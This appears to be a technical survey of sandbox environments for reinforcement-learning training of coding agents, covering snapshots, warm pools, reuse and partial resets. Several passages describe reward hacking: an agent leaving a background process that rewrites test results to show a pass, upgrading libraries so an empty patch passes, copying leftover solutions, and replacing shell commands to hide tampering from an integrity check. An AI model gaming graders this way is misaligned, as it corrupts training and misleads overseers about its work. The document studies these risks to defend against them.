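Clocks cause errors that depend on the age of the snapshot. When Firecracker takes a snapshot on common server processors, it notifies the guest's clock of the pause, but this does not set the correct time. If the clock still shows the time of the save after a restore, a recently issued security certificate may appear not yet valid. Correcting the clock can cause login sessions saved in the snapshot to expire. A test that relies on a one-hour session will pass at first and fail the next day.

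A snapshot may not include the other end of an open network connection. Firecracker does not guarantee that connections survive a restore, and according to libvirt, they may have timed out. If a service opens its only database connection at startup and cannot reconnect, the first request after a restore could fail and a correct patch could receive no reward. BunshinRL avoids duplicate connections by closing all external ones. DeltaBox moves the connection to the language model into a separate process that it neither copies nor restores.

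Changes to services outside the snapshot remain after a restore, just as they do with a fresh disk. According to Dong and colleagues, an agent can safely repeat a package download after a restore, but a write to a remote database requires database support, such as a transaction that can be cancelled. The simplest solution is often to put the database inside the snapshot, as in BunshinRL's web tasks. An operator can handle most of the other cases by correcting the clock, replacing secrets, reopening connections and testing the service before handing over the environment. This work adds to the acquisition time, and the restore times above do not include it.

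### Start-state snapshots and forks in mid-rollout

The same software can snapshot an environment before the agent's first action or mid-rollout, but only the earlier snapshot can provide a fresh environment. Validating in a fork of the agent's environment has the same flaw as grading in the agent's own sandbox, because the result can depend on anything the agent changed.

A more complete copy of a running container makes a worse fresh environment, because it includes any processes the agent left running. Suppose an agent starts a background process that waits for the tests to finish and then changes the result file to show a pass. A new container from the task's image doesn't have this process, but a live fork copies it, along with its memory and open files, so the false pass happens again.

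A fork used for exploration should preserve the agent's changes. Tree search needs them to continue from a promising point, and some variants of GRPO start additional rollouts from the middle of an earlier one. DeepSeek saves and restores microVMs mid-rollout when another job takes over the GPUs, so that the agent can later continue with its files and processes intact. In all of these cases, the final patch still needs to be validated from the starting state.

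During a search, DeltaBox also takes a checkpoint before running tests and restores it afterwards. This keeps the tests' caches and temporary files out of the agent's environment. The agent can still affect the test results, because the tests run in the state it created.

BunshinRL reuses mid-rollout states across rollouts. If a new rollout begins with the same tool calls as an earlier one, the system skips them and forks a saved copy of the resulting workspace. It can also predict later calls and run them in a fork while the model is still generating. Together, the two techniques shortened an epoch from 20.8 to 17.0 minutes. The share of tool calls they served rose from 40% in the first epoch to 65% in the third. The average reward in each of five epochs was the same as without the techniques.

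This reuse is reasonable when the workspace depends only on the calls that both rollouts made, but less so when chance affects the result. If a download fails the first time, every rollout that reuses the saved workspace starts with that failure, although some might have succeeded on their own. Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge that sharing random outcomes can alter the model's updates. Equal average rewards do not rule this out, because GRPO bases its updates on reward differences within each group.

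Even returning to the first checkpoint does not always produce a fresh environment, because DeltaBox's checkpoints do not include the guest kernel or files outside the task's repository. If an agent writes a solution to a temporary directory outside the repository, the file could remain afterward, and another branch in the same microVM might be able to read it. Restoring the whole microVM and its disk from a snapshot taken before the rollout removes the file.

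## Pools of ready environments

An operator can avoid the wait for an environment by creating it in advance. Engineers call this pooling, but they also use the word for reusing environments, which affects the reward differently.

A single-use warm pool is a set of environments that the operator starts in advance and deletes after one rollout or validation each. No earlier job has used them, so they are as fresh as environments created on request. The drawback is that they reserve capacity while they wait.

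In a reuse pool, an environment returns to the pool after a job and serves the next one. The operator creates fewer environments, but the next job begins with whatever the reset failed to remove. Both kinds of pool can deliver a sandbox in a fraction of a second, so a short acquisition time doesn't show whether the sandbox is fresh.

According to Kubernetes (2026), starting a new sandbox takes about a second, and a warm pool removes this delay. A batch tool for Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes sandbox manager, uses such pools for training runs. It calculates how many sandboxes a run needs, fills the pools, claims one sandbox for each task, and tears everything down at the end.

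Amazon's optional pool checks that a waiting sandbox still works and has the right processors and memory, then hands it over and starts a replacement. A sandbox that has waited a long time could also contain an outdated image. Yan and colleagues therefore identify each image by a digest, a fingerprint of its contents, rather than by a version tag, which can later point to a different image. If that happened, a waiting sandbox would no longer match a newly created one.

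### How many environments to keep ready

If every handover starts a replacement, the average number of creations in progress is

$$L = \lambda W$$

where *λ* is the number of requests per second and *W* is the average creation time. At 10 requests per second and 6.2 seconds per creation, about 62 replacements are in progress at any moment. The formula needs the mean creation time, not the median. In one set of Amazon's runs, the median wait for a grading sandbox was 5.5 seconds and the mean was 7.2.

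A pool with a target of 62 would often be empty, because the number of creations in progress fluctuates. If requests arrive independently, that number has a standard deviation of √62, or about 8. A target of 78 would then give about 97% of requests a sandbox immediately.

Training requests can arrive in bursts. One of Amazon's runs started 64 rollouts within a second, so a pool serving it would have needed either enough spare sandboxes for the whole group or a fast way to refill. Refilling a pool puts load on the same shared cluster services as creating sandboxes on request.

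A pool that refills too slowly can be slower than no pool. In one comparison at Amazon, a pool was limited to 32 sandboxes and 0.3 creations per second. It reused sandboxes after checking them, which should have reduced the need for new ones, but about half of the gradings (50.9%) still had to wait for a new sandbox, with a median wait of 38.6 seconds. Across all gradings, getting a sandbox took an average of 20.3 seconds with the pool and 7.2 seconds without it.

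Goyal, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Firepool*, describe how LinkedIn adjusts the size of its pools automatically. Firepool lends GPU workers, meaning containers with a GPU attached, to agents and trainers. Every 30 seconds, its controller calculates

$$\text{need} = \max(\text{floor} - \text{held},\ \text{demand} - \text{supply},\ 0)$$

The floor is the minimum number of workers to keep ready, and "held" counts the workers that occupy capacity. Demand is the number of workers that waiting and running jobs need. Supply includes workers that are starting, idle or running. With 12 jobs waiting, eight running and five workers starting, demand is 20 and supply is 13, so the controller creates seven workers if the floor and the capacity limits allow it. If it ignored the five starting workers, it would create 12, then create more on each pass until the first ones were ready.

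Goyal and colleagues base the calculation on the queue because the workers in a warm pool are idle by design. A controller based on processor or GPU use would shrink the pool just before a burst.

### Separate pools for separate images

A sandbox started from one project's image cannot serve a task from another project. Amazon's production runs used 24 to 88 images each, so a warm pool for such a run consists of smaller pools, one for each image.

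Splitting a pool by image requires more spare capacity in total, because sandboxes left idle during a quiet period for one image cannot serve requests during a busy period for another. If the 10 requests per second in the example are spread evenly over 88 images, each image has an average of 0.7 creations in progress. Giving about 97% of requests a sandbox immediately then takes three sandboxes per image, or 264 in total, compared with 78 if every sandbox could serve every request.

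Goyal and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of reinforcement learning rollouts. As the number of different environments grew to 64, the share of requests that separate pools could serve with a ready environment fell from 85% to 68%. The separate pools held 2.15 times the capacity of an always-on pool sized for peak demand, compared with 1.06 times for a single shared pool.

One way to share a pool is to prepare each environment only partly. Graviet and colleagues recommend pools at several stages: a basic runtime, an image with the necessary tools, a checked-out repository, and a repository with its dependencies installed. The scheduler would choose the idle environment that needs the least further work. Preparing an environment further in advance leaves less to do when a task arrives, but it also narrows the range of tasks the environment suits, from almost any task for a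 basic runtime to only a few once dependencies are installed.

The recommendation follows from their startup measurements, but they did not test such a pool. It also makes the distinction between using fresh environments and reusing old ones less clear. The environment the scheduler chooses is fresh if its repository and packages come from a clean build, but used if an earlier rollout installed them.

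### Amazon's prewarming experiment

Yan and colleagues tested a single-use warm pool in three pairs of training runs, each with 16 GPUs and 128 rollouts in progress. In each pair, one run created grading sandboxes on request and the other took them from the pool, while both created exploration sandboxes on request. The two runs in a pair ran at the same time on the same cluster, and each lasted 25 steps and used 88 tasks. The pool kept two sandboxes ready for each combination of image and starting revision, and removed a sandbox after 2,100 seconds without a request for its image.

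The pool served 93% to 96% of gradings from ready sandboxes. Averaged over the runs' medians, the acquisition time fell from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds. The reserved processor-hours, which cover both exploration and grading sandboxes, rose sharply:

| Pair | On request | With the pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | 681 | 2.42 |
| 2 | 249 | 652 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 295 | 691 | 2.34 |

The average ratio was 2.46, and most of the increase came from sandboxes waiting in the pool. With 88 tasks and two sandboxes for each, up to 176 sandboxes could be waiting while 128 rollouts were in progress.

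The runs with a pool reached step 24 in 9.4% less time, but this probably overstates the benefit. In two pairs, most of the difference came from a first step that was about 400 seconds shorter, far more than the grading wait the pool removed. From step 2 to step 24, the average step was 8.7 seconds shorter with the pool, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer. The learner's computation also took about 20 seconds less in those runs, which a faster sandbox cannot directly explain. The experiment therefore did not establish a speedup after the first step.

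The test also did not rule out a change in step time. With three pairs, the smallest change the engineers could expect to detect was about 39 seconds, or 24% of a normal step, but the pool saved only about six seconds per grading. The width of the interval suggests that detecting a six-second change in step time would take roughly 30 pairs.

The pool added about 400 processor-hours per run, or 200 sandbox-hours, which cost $20 to $40 at the list prices used earlier. The 16 GPUs cost about $320 per hour, so by a rough calculation the pool would have to save 4 to 7.5 minutes per run, or 9 to 18 seconds per step, to pay for itself. The measured average saving was 8.7 seconds per step, just below that range, but the uncertainty is too large to say whether the pool was worth its price. Amazon now creates sandboxes on request by default and offers prewarming as an option.

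### Idle timeouts

Most of the extra cost came from waiting sandboxes, so the engineers tested removing them sooner by replaying the recorded requests with an idle timeout of 300 seconds instead of 2,100. The pool still had a sandbox ready for 94.5% to 97.7% of gradings, with about half the idle hours. If that held in a real run, prewarming would need to save only about half as much time to pay for itself.

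The shorter timeout probably loses so little because requests for the same image come close together. In one of Amazon's campaigns, about 80% of repeated requests within a run arrived less than ten seconds after the previous one. However, the replay is somewhat optimistic because it kept the original timing of every rollout and ignored the creation rate limits. At the original 2,100-second setting, it gave warm shares 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points higher than the real runs.

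Goyal and colleagues simulated idle timeouts for LinkedIn's reuse pool, where a worker takes 22 seconds to start. They compared each setting with an always-on pool sized for peak demand. The results for bursts of requests were:

| Setting | Capacity held | Added median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15-second timeout | 0.37× | 0.64 s |
| 60-second timeout | 0.48× | 0.27 s |
| 120-second timeout | 0.62× | 0.13 s |
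| 900-second timeout | 1.48× | 0.09 s |
| Fresh worker for each job | 0.65× | 23.0 s |

The 900-second timeout held more capacity than the always-on pool. During a burst, the controller starts extra workers, but earlier jobs often finish before the new workers are ready. The timeout then keeps the surplus workers for another 15 minutes. The researchers recommend a timeout slightly longer than the normal pause between a caller's jobs.

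Creating a fresh worker for each job did not use the least capacity either, because each worker occupies its place for 22 seconds before starting a job that may last only two seconds. In Amazon's replays of eight recorded workloads, by contrast, creating grading sandboxes on request always used the fewest sandbox-hours, probably because creation takes less time there relative to the tests.

An operator can try to predict the next request instead of keeping a stock of idle environments. *SpecBox* (2026) describes an agent-serving system that starts a sandbox while the model is still writing the command that will need it. The system predicts which sandbox to start from the user's request, the unfinished plan and earlier runs. Predicting earlier shortens the wait more, but the prediction is less reliable and can waste capacity on the wrong sandbox.

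Prediction should be easier for validation because the image the grader will need is known from the start of a rollout, so the trainer only has to predict when the agent will finish. A sandbox requested a minute too early would still sit idle for far less time than one that stays in a pool for the full 2,100 seconds.

### What Firepool keeps warm

The case for reusing environments is stronger in LinkedIn's system, where a GPU worker takes 20 to 35 seconds to start even with the image already on the machine. The worker has to get a GPU, fetch credentials and run several setup programs, while the job itself may take only a few seconds.

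Firepool keeps the container running with its GPU assigned and setup complete. All workers in a pool start from the same base image, which contains the large, slowly changing software. The rest arrives with each job:

- **Code:** The worker downloads the job's code as an archive and unpacks it. Delivering a package of a few megabytes and starting the job takes about 0.4 seconds.
- **Python packages:** The worker installs any extra packages on a caller's first job and keeps them for that caller's later jobs.
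- **Arrangement of workers:** If a job needs several workers, Firepool tells them how to find each other when the job starts.

This late binding lets different experiments share a pool, but only if it is quick. In the simulation with 64 environments, the shared pool lost its advantage in capacity when preparing each job took 30 seconds.

Over a sampled 14-hour peak period in production, Firepool served 94.7% of 3,206 requests without creating a worker. The researchers also compared reusing workers with creating a fresh one for every job, on a machine with H200 GPUs and with each pool limited to two GPUs. A loop of agents calling tools took a median of 119 seconds with reuse and 1,554 seconds with fresh workers, about 13 times as long. A reinforcement learning loop with rollouts, evaluations and updates took 163 seconds with reuse and 1,762 seconds with fresh workers, about 10.8 times as long.

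These speedups depend heavily on the test conditions. The jobs were placeholders that lasted 0.5 to 4 seconds, and with only two GPUs, each fresh worker had to wait for an earlier one to be deleted. Longer jobs benefit less. In a simulation that compared Firepool's normal reuse with a version that gave every job a new session label, the speedup fell below 1.1 for agent jobs longer than about 100 seconds and for reinforcement learning jobs longer than about 200 seconds.

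Firepool can also get some of this speed without reuse, by keeping up to three standby workers on a GPU that is running a job. A standby has finished its setup but has not run a job and uses no GPU memory, so it can take over as soon as the current job ends. In a test with 300 short jobs, no idle worker was available for 117, and standbys served 101 of those. When a standby took over, the median wait was 0.94 seconds, compared with 51 seconds without standbys, and the whole loop was three times as fast. Most of the other jobs in the test ran on workers that an earlier job had used.

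Firepool's workload is different from grading patches. A grading sandbox usually needs no GPU and starts in seconds if the image is cached. If the sandbox takes 6.2 seconds to acquire and the tests run for a minute, eliminating the wait makes validation only 1.1 times as fast.

### What Firepool cleans between jobs

When a job ends, a small program in the worker kills all the job's processes, which also frees the GPU memory, and checks that they are gone. It then empties the code directory, shared memory, the job's GPU accounting files and any storage volumes marked for wiping. If it cannot confirm that the worker is clean, Firepool deletes the worker. The reset took 9 milliseconds after a clean job and 1.67 seconds in the worst case the researchers constructed.

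The reset deliberately leaves the installed Python packages in place. Later jobs can add or upgrade packages, but Firepool removes none until it retires the worker. Firepool reuses a worker only for the caller that used it last, to stop leftover state from reaching other users. A caller can also label its jobs by session. When the session changes, the old worker by default runs at most one more job before Firepool retires it.

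These rules protect callers from each other, but in training the caller may be the trainer. Eight rollouts of one task then count as jobs from the same caller, and if one rollout upgrades a package, the next can start with the upgraded version. That may be acceptable for a tool that runs the same trusted code each time, but validation must start from the declared state. Firepool lets a caller request a single-use worker for such cases.

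### Reused databases in BIRD-RL

Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BIRD-RL*, use a reuse pool for the exploration environments themselves. They train models to repair faulty database queries, and a separate container with its own copy of a large database for every rollout would take too much space. Their system keeps a fixed number of copies of each database and lends one to each rollout:

1. The rollout receives an identifier that stays the same until it ends.
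2. A registry links the identifier to one copy of the database, so every query the agent runs sees the effects of its earlier ones.
3. The copy returns to the pool when the agent submits its answer, or after a timeout if the rollout fails.
4. If the rollout changed the copy, the system marks it as needing a reset.
5. The system restores a marked copy only when it assigns that copy to another rollout.

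Postponing the reset avoids contention when many rollouts end together, but the next rollout has to wait for the reset to finish. Qu and colleagues report that the design improves space use by a factor of 12.8 on their SQLite workload. They warn that reusing databases without tracking changes lets one rollout affect another and destabilises training.

The agent in this system has only two tools, one for running queries and one for submitting an answer. Almost everything it can change is in the database, so restoring the database should undo nearly all of its changes. A coding agent with a shell can change far more of its environment, so a reset must undo changes in many more places.

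## Partial resets and the state they leave behind

Before reusing a coding agent's sandbox, an operator has to choose which of the agent's changes to undo. A partial reset undoes only some of them.

Most of the state that a partial reset leaves behind is harmless. A log file that no program opens again cannot change a reward, but a leftover library upgrade can make a failing patch pass. The operator needs a way to tell which leftover changes can affect rewards.

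### Three conditions for a loophole

A partial reset leaves a loophole when three statements are true of the same piece of state:

1. Code produced by the agent can write it.
2. The check reads it.
3. The reset does not restore it.

If *W* is the state that agent-produced code can write, *R* the state that the check reads and *S* the state that the reset restores, a loophole exists when

$$(W \cap R) \setminus S \neq \varnothing$$

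An agent's code includes the patch it submits as well as the commands it runs during the rollout. The tests run the patched program, so a patch can write to the validation environment even though the agent never had a shell there. A Python test run also reads the interpreter, every library the project imports, and configuration files from several directories, and it may depend on environment variables or a free network port.

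For example, an agent has to fix a date calculation that fails with the installed version of a library. It upgrades the library and submits a patch that changes only a comment. If the operator restores the repository and runs the tests in the same sandbox, the tests load the new version and pass. In a fresh sandbox, they load the old version and fail. The results differ because the agent could write to the library's directory, the tests read from it, and the reset didn't restore it.

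Removing any of the three conditions closes the loophole. For instance, Amazon mounts the program that runs the trainer's commands as read-only, so that code in the sandbox cannot overwrite it. A grader can avoid reading suspect state, perhaps by running the tests with its own copy of the libraries. Replay in a fresh environment removes the third condition for everything inside the sandbox, so the operator doesn't have to know what the tests read.

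With a partial reset, the operator has to know which leftover state can affect the next run, and this differs between tasks. The same reset may be safe for a project whose tests only do arithmetic and unsafe for one whose tests start a web server. Restoring more than necessary takes some extra time, but restoring too little can change the reward.

### What git reset and git clean restore

A common quick reset uses two git commands. `git reset --hard` returns every tracked file to a chosen revision, and `git clean` deletes untracked files. Together they undo most of what an agent did to the source code, but git covers only one directory tree, so changes elsewhere on the machine remain.

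| Part of the state | What agent-produced code can write | How the check may read it | Do the git commands restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository files | edited source code, new files | the tests run the code | mostly |
| Installed packages | a newer or modified library | the tests import it | no |
| Home and temporary directories | configuration files, caches, a saved solution | tools load the configuration, tests reuse the cache | no |
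| Settings | environment variables, time zone | programs read them at startup | no |
| Processes | a background server, a stuck test | the tests connect to it or compete with it for memory | no |
| Databases | changed rows, new accounts | the tests query them | only if git tracks the database file |

Every row except the first can meet all three conditions after such a reset. Whether it does depends on the tests.

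Even the first row has exceptions. By default, `git clean` skips files that git is set to ignore, which often include compiled code and caches. Neither command restores the repository's configuration or its hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically at events such as checking out a revision. Yan and colleagues therefore include the hooks and configuration in the state that Amazon's service tracks.

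The git commands can also restore the wrong state. Some of Amazon's images contain edits that are not part of the declared revision. Resetting to that revision removes the edits, so the reused sandbox differs from a fresh one even if no agent touched it. This difference can change a verdict, though it isn't a loophole by the definition above because the agent did not create it. In another case at Amazon, a reset wiped the workspace, including the task's repository. The pool then had to supply fresh sandboxes, so the mistake wasted time but did not affect the reward.

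Processes are hard to clean up because they can detach from the command that started them. Amazon's service keeps one shell open in each sandbox, so the sandbox's next user would inherit the shell's working directory, environment variables and background processes.

On a reset, the service kills the command's process group, a set of processes that Linux can stop together. An earlier version left up to two child processes running. The corrected version removed all child processes in seven of eight test scenarios. In the eighth, one survived because it had started its own session and so left the group. Amazon's separate state check finds and kills such processes. A sandbox that responds normally is not necessarily clean. Before the correction, the health check still accepted some sandboxes that leftover processes had made unusable.

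### Amazon's planted-residue test

To find out whether the problems listed in the table occur, Yan and colleagues planted residue in sandboxes, leaving changes for the next grading to encounter. The test combined this residue with real patches and had three arms, each with 787 gradings on 86 task instances. One arm reused sandboxes after a plain reset. Another used checked reuse, in which the service compares a used sandbox with a record of its starting state and then restores or deletes it. Yan and colleagues do not describe the third arm, which was probably a control with fresh sandboxes.

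The plain reset produced 64 wrong outcomes. These included all 60 gradings in that arm that followed a poisoned one, meaning a grading that had left the planted residue behind. The reset therefore failed every time there was something harmful to remove. Checked reuse produced no wrong outcomes.

The engineers do not explain the other four errors, which may have come from state that ordinary test runs left behind or from unreliable tests. They also do not report how many of the 64 errors were false passes and how many were false failures, although the two affect training differently.

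The plain reset's overall error rate of 8.1% depends on how much residue the engineers planted, so it is not an estimate of the error rate in production. The 60 failures out of 60 are more informative, because they show that a plain reset can leave state that changes verdicts and that the test could detect this. This makes the zero errors for checked reuse more credible.

Zero errors in a sample do not imply an error rate of zero. If checked reuse fails on a share *p* of task instances, the chance of seeing no failure on 86 independent instances is (1 − *p*)⁸⁶. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

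$$(1-p)^{86} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/86} \approx 3.4\%$$

Yan and colleagues give the bound per instance because gradings of the same instance share an image, a set of packages and a test suite. There were about nine gradings per instance, and if checked reuse misses a file that one project's tests read, it will probably miss the file in all nine, so they count as roughly one independent trial. Using the 787 gradings instead would give a misleadingly low bound of about 0.4%.

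Even 3.4% may be too low a bound, because a grading tests the defence only if there was residue left before it. If the arm with checked reuse also had 60 gradings that followed a poisoned one, these covered at most 60 instances, and the same calculation gives a bound of at least 4.9%.

Planted residue can't be used to estimate how often trained agents leave such state by themselves, because the engineers chose its amount and kind and could plant only changes they had thought of. A separate comparison of checked reuse and single-use sandboxes in training doesn't settle the question either. Yan and colleagues knew of no task in that comparison whose verdict depended on whether the sandbox was reused, so they do not claim that the checks were necessary for those tasks.

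### How far one poisoned sandbox spreads

In a reused sandbox, a change made during one grading can affect every later one until the operator restores or deletes the sandbox.

Let *q* be the probability that a grading poisons a clean sandbox, and let *n* be the number of gradings per sandbox. If the effect persists, the *k*-th grading runs in a sandbox that is already poisoned with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1). Averaging over all *n* gradings gives

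$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-q)^{k-1}\right] = 1 - \frac{1-(1-q)^n}{nq}$$

For *q* = 2% and *n* = 8, about 6.7% of gradings run in a poisoned sandbox on average. The chance rises from zero for the first grading to 13.2% for the eighth. Amazon allows at most eight reuses, which could mean nine gradings per sandbox. The average would then be 7.6%.

When *q* is small, the average is roughly *q*(*n* − 1)/2, or 3.5*q* for eight gradings. If the operator runs only four gradings in each sandbox, the average falls to 3.0%, but the operator needs twice as many sandboxes. The 2% is an assumption for the example. A grading in a poisoned sandbox gets a wrong verdict only if its result depends on the changed state, so 6.7% is the share of gradings at risk, not the error rate.

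### False failures and linked rewards

Leftover state can also make a correct patch fail, even if no agent has attempted anything improper. If an earlier test left a server running, the next run may be unable to open the same network port. A test that creates a user account can fail because the account already exists, and a stuck process can use up the memory that the next test needs.

In a related case at Amazon, a sandbox was defective before its first use. It was then reused for three more gradings, and Yan and colleagues count four wrong scores of zero. They never found the cause, because the service had deleted the sandbox before anyone inspected it. With single-use sandboxes, the same fault would probably have affected only one score. Restoring the sandbox to its recorded starting state might not have helped, because that state may already have contained the fault.

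These errors are also unevenly distributed. The earlier estimate that 7.7% of groups contain a false pass assumed that wrong verdicts are independent, but one change in a reused sandbox can cause several wrong verdicts. Each of Amazon's tasks has its own image, so leftover state in the pool passes between rollouts of the same task, and GRPO compares those rollouts with each other.

Suppose a grader checks eight failed rollouts of one task one after another in the same sandbox. The third patch leaves behind a changed library, too late to affect its own result, and this makes the remaining five pass. The average reward is 5/8, so with plain mean-centring the five false passes each receive an advantage of +3/8 and the other three rollouts each receive −5/8. In fresh sandboxes, all eight would have failed and the group would have had no effect on the update. Here the update reinforces five rollouts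 because they were graded after the third, and discourages the third even though it caused the false passes.

The same thing can happen to a group of eight correct patches. If the third breaks the sandbox for the remaining five, the first three receive +5/8 and the rest receive −3/8. When grading order is unrelated to what the agents did, such errors mostly add noise to training. They are still hard to notice, because grading a patch again in the same sandbox will probably give the same wrong result.

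### Private state in shared applications

Some systems deliberately share more than a used sandbox. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The system lets many rollouts use the same running web server and database, instead of starting new ones for each rollout, while keeping each rollout's data separate.

Each rollout has a state capsule, a private collection of everything its actions can change. The developers first list the databases, files, browser profiles and other resources that a family of tasks can modify. They then assign each resource to one of three classes:

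- **Authoritative state**, such as database rows and the user's files, exists as private changes on top of a shared, unchanging base.
- **Derived state**, such as caches and search indexes, goes into a private area, and the system can rebuild it if that costs less than copying it.
- **Ephemeral state**, such as a display or a temporary connection, is new each time the system activates a capsule.

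If two agents use the same online shop, both send requests to one server. Each request includes its rollout's ID, which the server uses to select the right database branch, login session and cache. An item one agent puts in its cart should therefore not appear in the other's.

The system resets a rollout while the server keeps running. It stops accepting the rollout's requests and waits for work in progress to finish. It prepares a clean capsule and switches all the connections to it at once. The capsule has a new version number, so the system can reject a delayed request meant for the old capsule.

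In terms of the three conditions, CUA-Sandbox relies on directing every write to a private place. The developers express this as a requirement that the writable states of any two rollouts have nothing in common:

$$W_i \cap W_j = \varnothing \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

The requirement holds only if the list of resources is complete. If the application keeps a discount in the server's memory and nobody listed it, one agent's change to it could affect another rollout running at the same time, and resetting the first agent's capsule would not undo the change. Yan, Jiao and colleagues use a private copy for resources they cannot separate reliably, but this gives up part of the saving.

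The time saved by a reset varied greatly between applications:

| Application | Reset speed relative to separate Docker environments |
|---|---|
| Online shop (WebArena) | 1.03× |
| Shop administration (WebArena) | 1.20× |
| Classified advertisements (VisualWebArena) | 2.66× |
| Desktop (OSWorld) | 3.17× |
| Online shop (VisualWebArena) | 4.99× |
| GitLab (WebArena) | 5.51× |
| Reddit (VisualWebArena) | 7.29× |

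Resets were thus barely faster for one of the shops. Sharing processes saved memory more reliably in a test with eight web environments. Copy-on-write storage alone reduced the application processes' memory use from 15,600 to 13,900 MiB, and sharing the processes as well reduced it to 3,300 MiB.

On one WebArena task, the developers measured a reset at 1.9 seconds when the system managed only the database and 3.0 seconds when it also managed the other state. Skipping that other state would cut the reset time by about a third, and it would have been harmless on this task because the agent only had to read information. On a task that changes files or login sessions, the same shortcut could create a loophole.

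### How well the developers tested isolation

CUA-Sandbox tests isolation most directly at the moment of the switch. In 100 stress trials, the full procedure never exposed a request to a mixture of old and new state and never switched while a request was in progress. When Yan, Jiao and colleagues switched directly, without waiting, both errors occurred in every trial. The full procedure also rejected all 100 requests that arrived while the rollout was frozen.

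This supports the switching procedure, but it is little evidence that the list of resources is complete. A cache missing from the list would pass the test, because the procedure only handles listed resources. The developers call for further isolation tests with more varied writes, longer rollouts and more environments at once.

The developers also compared task scores in CUA-Sandbox with those in separate Docker environments. CUA-Sandbox had the higher score in all 12 combinations of four models and three benchmarks. The developers take this as evidence that sharing preserves the agents' performance, but it is weak evidence of isolation. If the two systems were equivalent, each should score higher about half the time, and CUA-Sandbox would be unlikely to score higher all 12 times by chance. One model's score on OSWorld rose from 24.4% to 34.4%, so something about the environment probably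 changed for the agents.

A faster system with fewer timeouts would score higher because the evaluation counts unresolved environment errors as failures. That explanation is harmless, but leftover or shared state could also raise scores, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

The training results are more reassuring. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each system and tested both versions in the same reference setup. The CUA-Sandbox version scored 13.1% on WebArena, 27.0% on VisualWebArena and 26.0% on OSWorld, compared with 12.9%, 27.0% and 25.5% for the Docker version. If the CUA-Sandbox version had learned to depend on state leaking between rollouts, it should have lost that advantage in the reference setup and might well have scored lower. But the reinforcement learning covered only 1,600 task instances in a single pass, which may be too little for the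 model to learn a rare exploit.

### Best-effort cleanup at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's platform reuses containers for its smallest jobs. Its function-call service, FnCall, runs short programs such as programming-contest solutions, compilation jobs and GPU kernels (small routines that run on a graphics processor). According to Huang and colleagues, FnCall runs each task in an existing container, then cleans up the task's state on a best-effort basis. A small set of containers can therefore handle many calls.

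Best-effort cleanup means the service tries to remove what a task left behind but does not guarantee success. Huang and colleagues rate FnCall lowest for isolation among the platform's four sandbox types, below containers, microVMs and full virtual machines. The caller chooses the type and also has to judge whether leftover state could affect the reward.

They recommend FnCall for stateless tasks, which need nothing from earlier calls. Such a task can still leave state behind. For example, a contest solution that only has to read numbers and print an answer could also write files to a temporary directory or start a background process.

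The risk is small if little of the container's state can influence the result. When a separate program compares the printed answer with the expected one, the result depends mainly on the compiler, the runtime libraries and the input. A full test suite for a software project depends on far more of the container's state.

Speed measurements are more vulnerable to leftover state, because a process still running from an earlier task can slow the next one. For performance-sensitive work, FnCall can reserve a GPU for a single container. This stops other containers from interfering with the measurement, but it does not by itself remove what an earlier task left in the same container.

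### Graders that trust mutable state

A reset is only as reliable as the tools that carry it out. If the operator cleans and grades in a sandbox the agent controlled, the agent may have changed the shell, the compiler or the test runner. The grader would then run altered programs even if every file in the repository is correct.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, assume that such tools will fail. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a model to work as a group of cooperating agents in 147 environments. Every one to three days during the run, the team audited the environments by checking 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs of reward hacking and technical faults. By the end, it had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. These fixes cover many kinds of problem, so the number doesn't measure how common leftover state was.

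The agents had administrator rights inside the sandbox, so they could rewrite almost any file, including system libraries, the inputs to the check and the program that ran the platform's commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox and keep the reference answers on a server outside it. They put hidden tests into the sandbox only when the grader needs them.

The server also checks for tampering. It lists the programming tools and graded inputs when it sets up the environment, then makes a new list and compares the two before giving any credit. The lists include when each file last changed. Linux records this as two separate times. An agent can set the modification time to any value, but it could falsify the change time only by resetting the system clock, which the sandbox does not permit.

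This method shares a weakness with any check run inside a used sandbox. The server gets the list by running ordinary commands in the sandbox, and an agent could replace those commands with versions that hide its changes. The list would show the replacement of a single command, but it might not show a coordinated replacement of several. Zarov and colleagues have not seen an agent do this. An operator can avoid the problem by inspecting the disk from outside or by running the check in a fresh sandbox.

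### Accidents and learned exploitation

Leftover state can cause a false pass even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. An agent may upgrade a library because the old version gives an error, then solve the task in a way that works only with the new one. If the upgrade survives the reset, the false pass is an accident. It becomes learned exploitation when the reward makes the behaviour more common during training. Whether this happens depends on which rollout benefits from the leftover state, and therefore on which sandbox the operator reuses.

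The danger is greatest when the operator partially resets the agent's own sandbox and grades the patch there. The rollout that upgraded the library then earns reward for the upgrade, and the training update makes similar upgrades more likely, even if the model has no information that the reset is incomplete. After enough training updates, the model may routinely change libraries even when a proper repair would be easy.

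Reusing an exploration environment for another rollout can teach agents to search for leftover solutions. If an earlier agent left a finished solution in a temporary directory, a later agent can copy it and pass, and training then rewards the later agent for searching the directory. Validating every patch in a fresh environment doesn't prevent this, because a correct copy would still pass. Operators also have to keep the exploration environments clean.

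Agents have less reason to leave anything behind in a reused validation environment, because any benefit goes to the patches validated next and not to the rollout responsible. If those patches belong to the same group, their higher rewards even lower that rollout's advantage, as in the example with the changed library. Most errors from this kind of reuse should therefore remain accidental.

The exception is a patch that manipulates its own verdict and leaves the manipulation in place. It would also earn a false pass in a fresh sandbox, so reuse does not create the exploit but spreads its effect to other rollouts. Training can then raise the rate at which sandboxes become poisoned. If that rate rose from 2% to 10% of gradings, the share of gradings that run in an already poisoned sandbox would rise from 6.7% to about 29% with eight uses per sandbox, and many of the affected patches would contain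 no exploit.

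## Checking a cheap reset against a fresh environment

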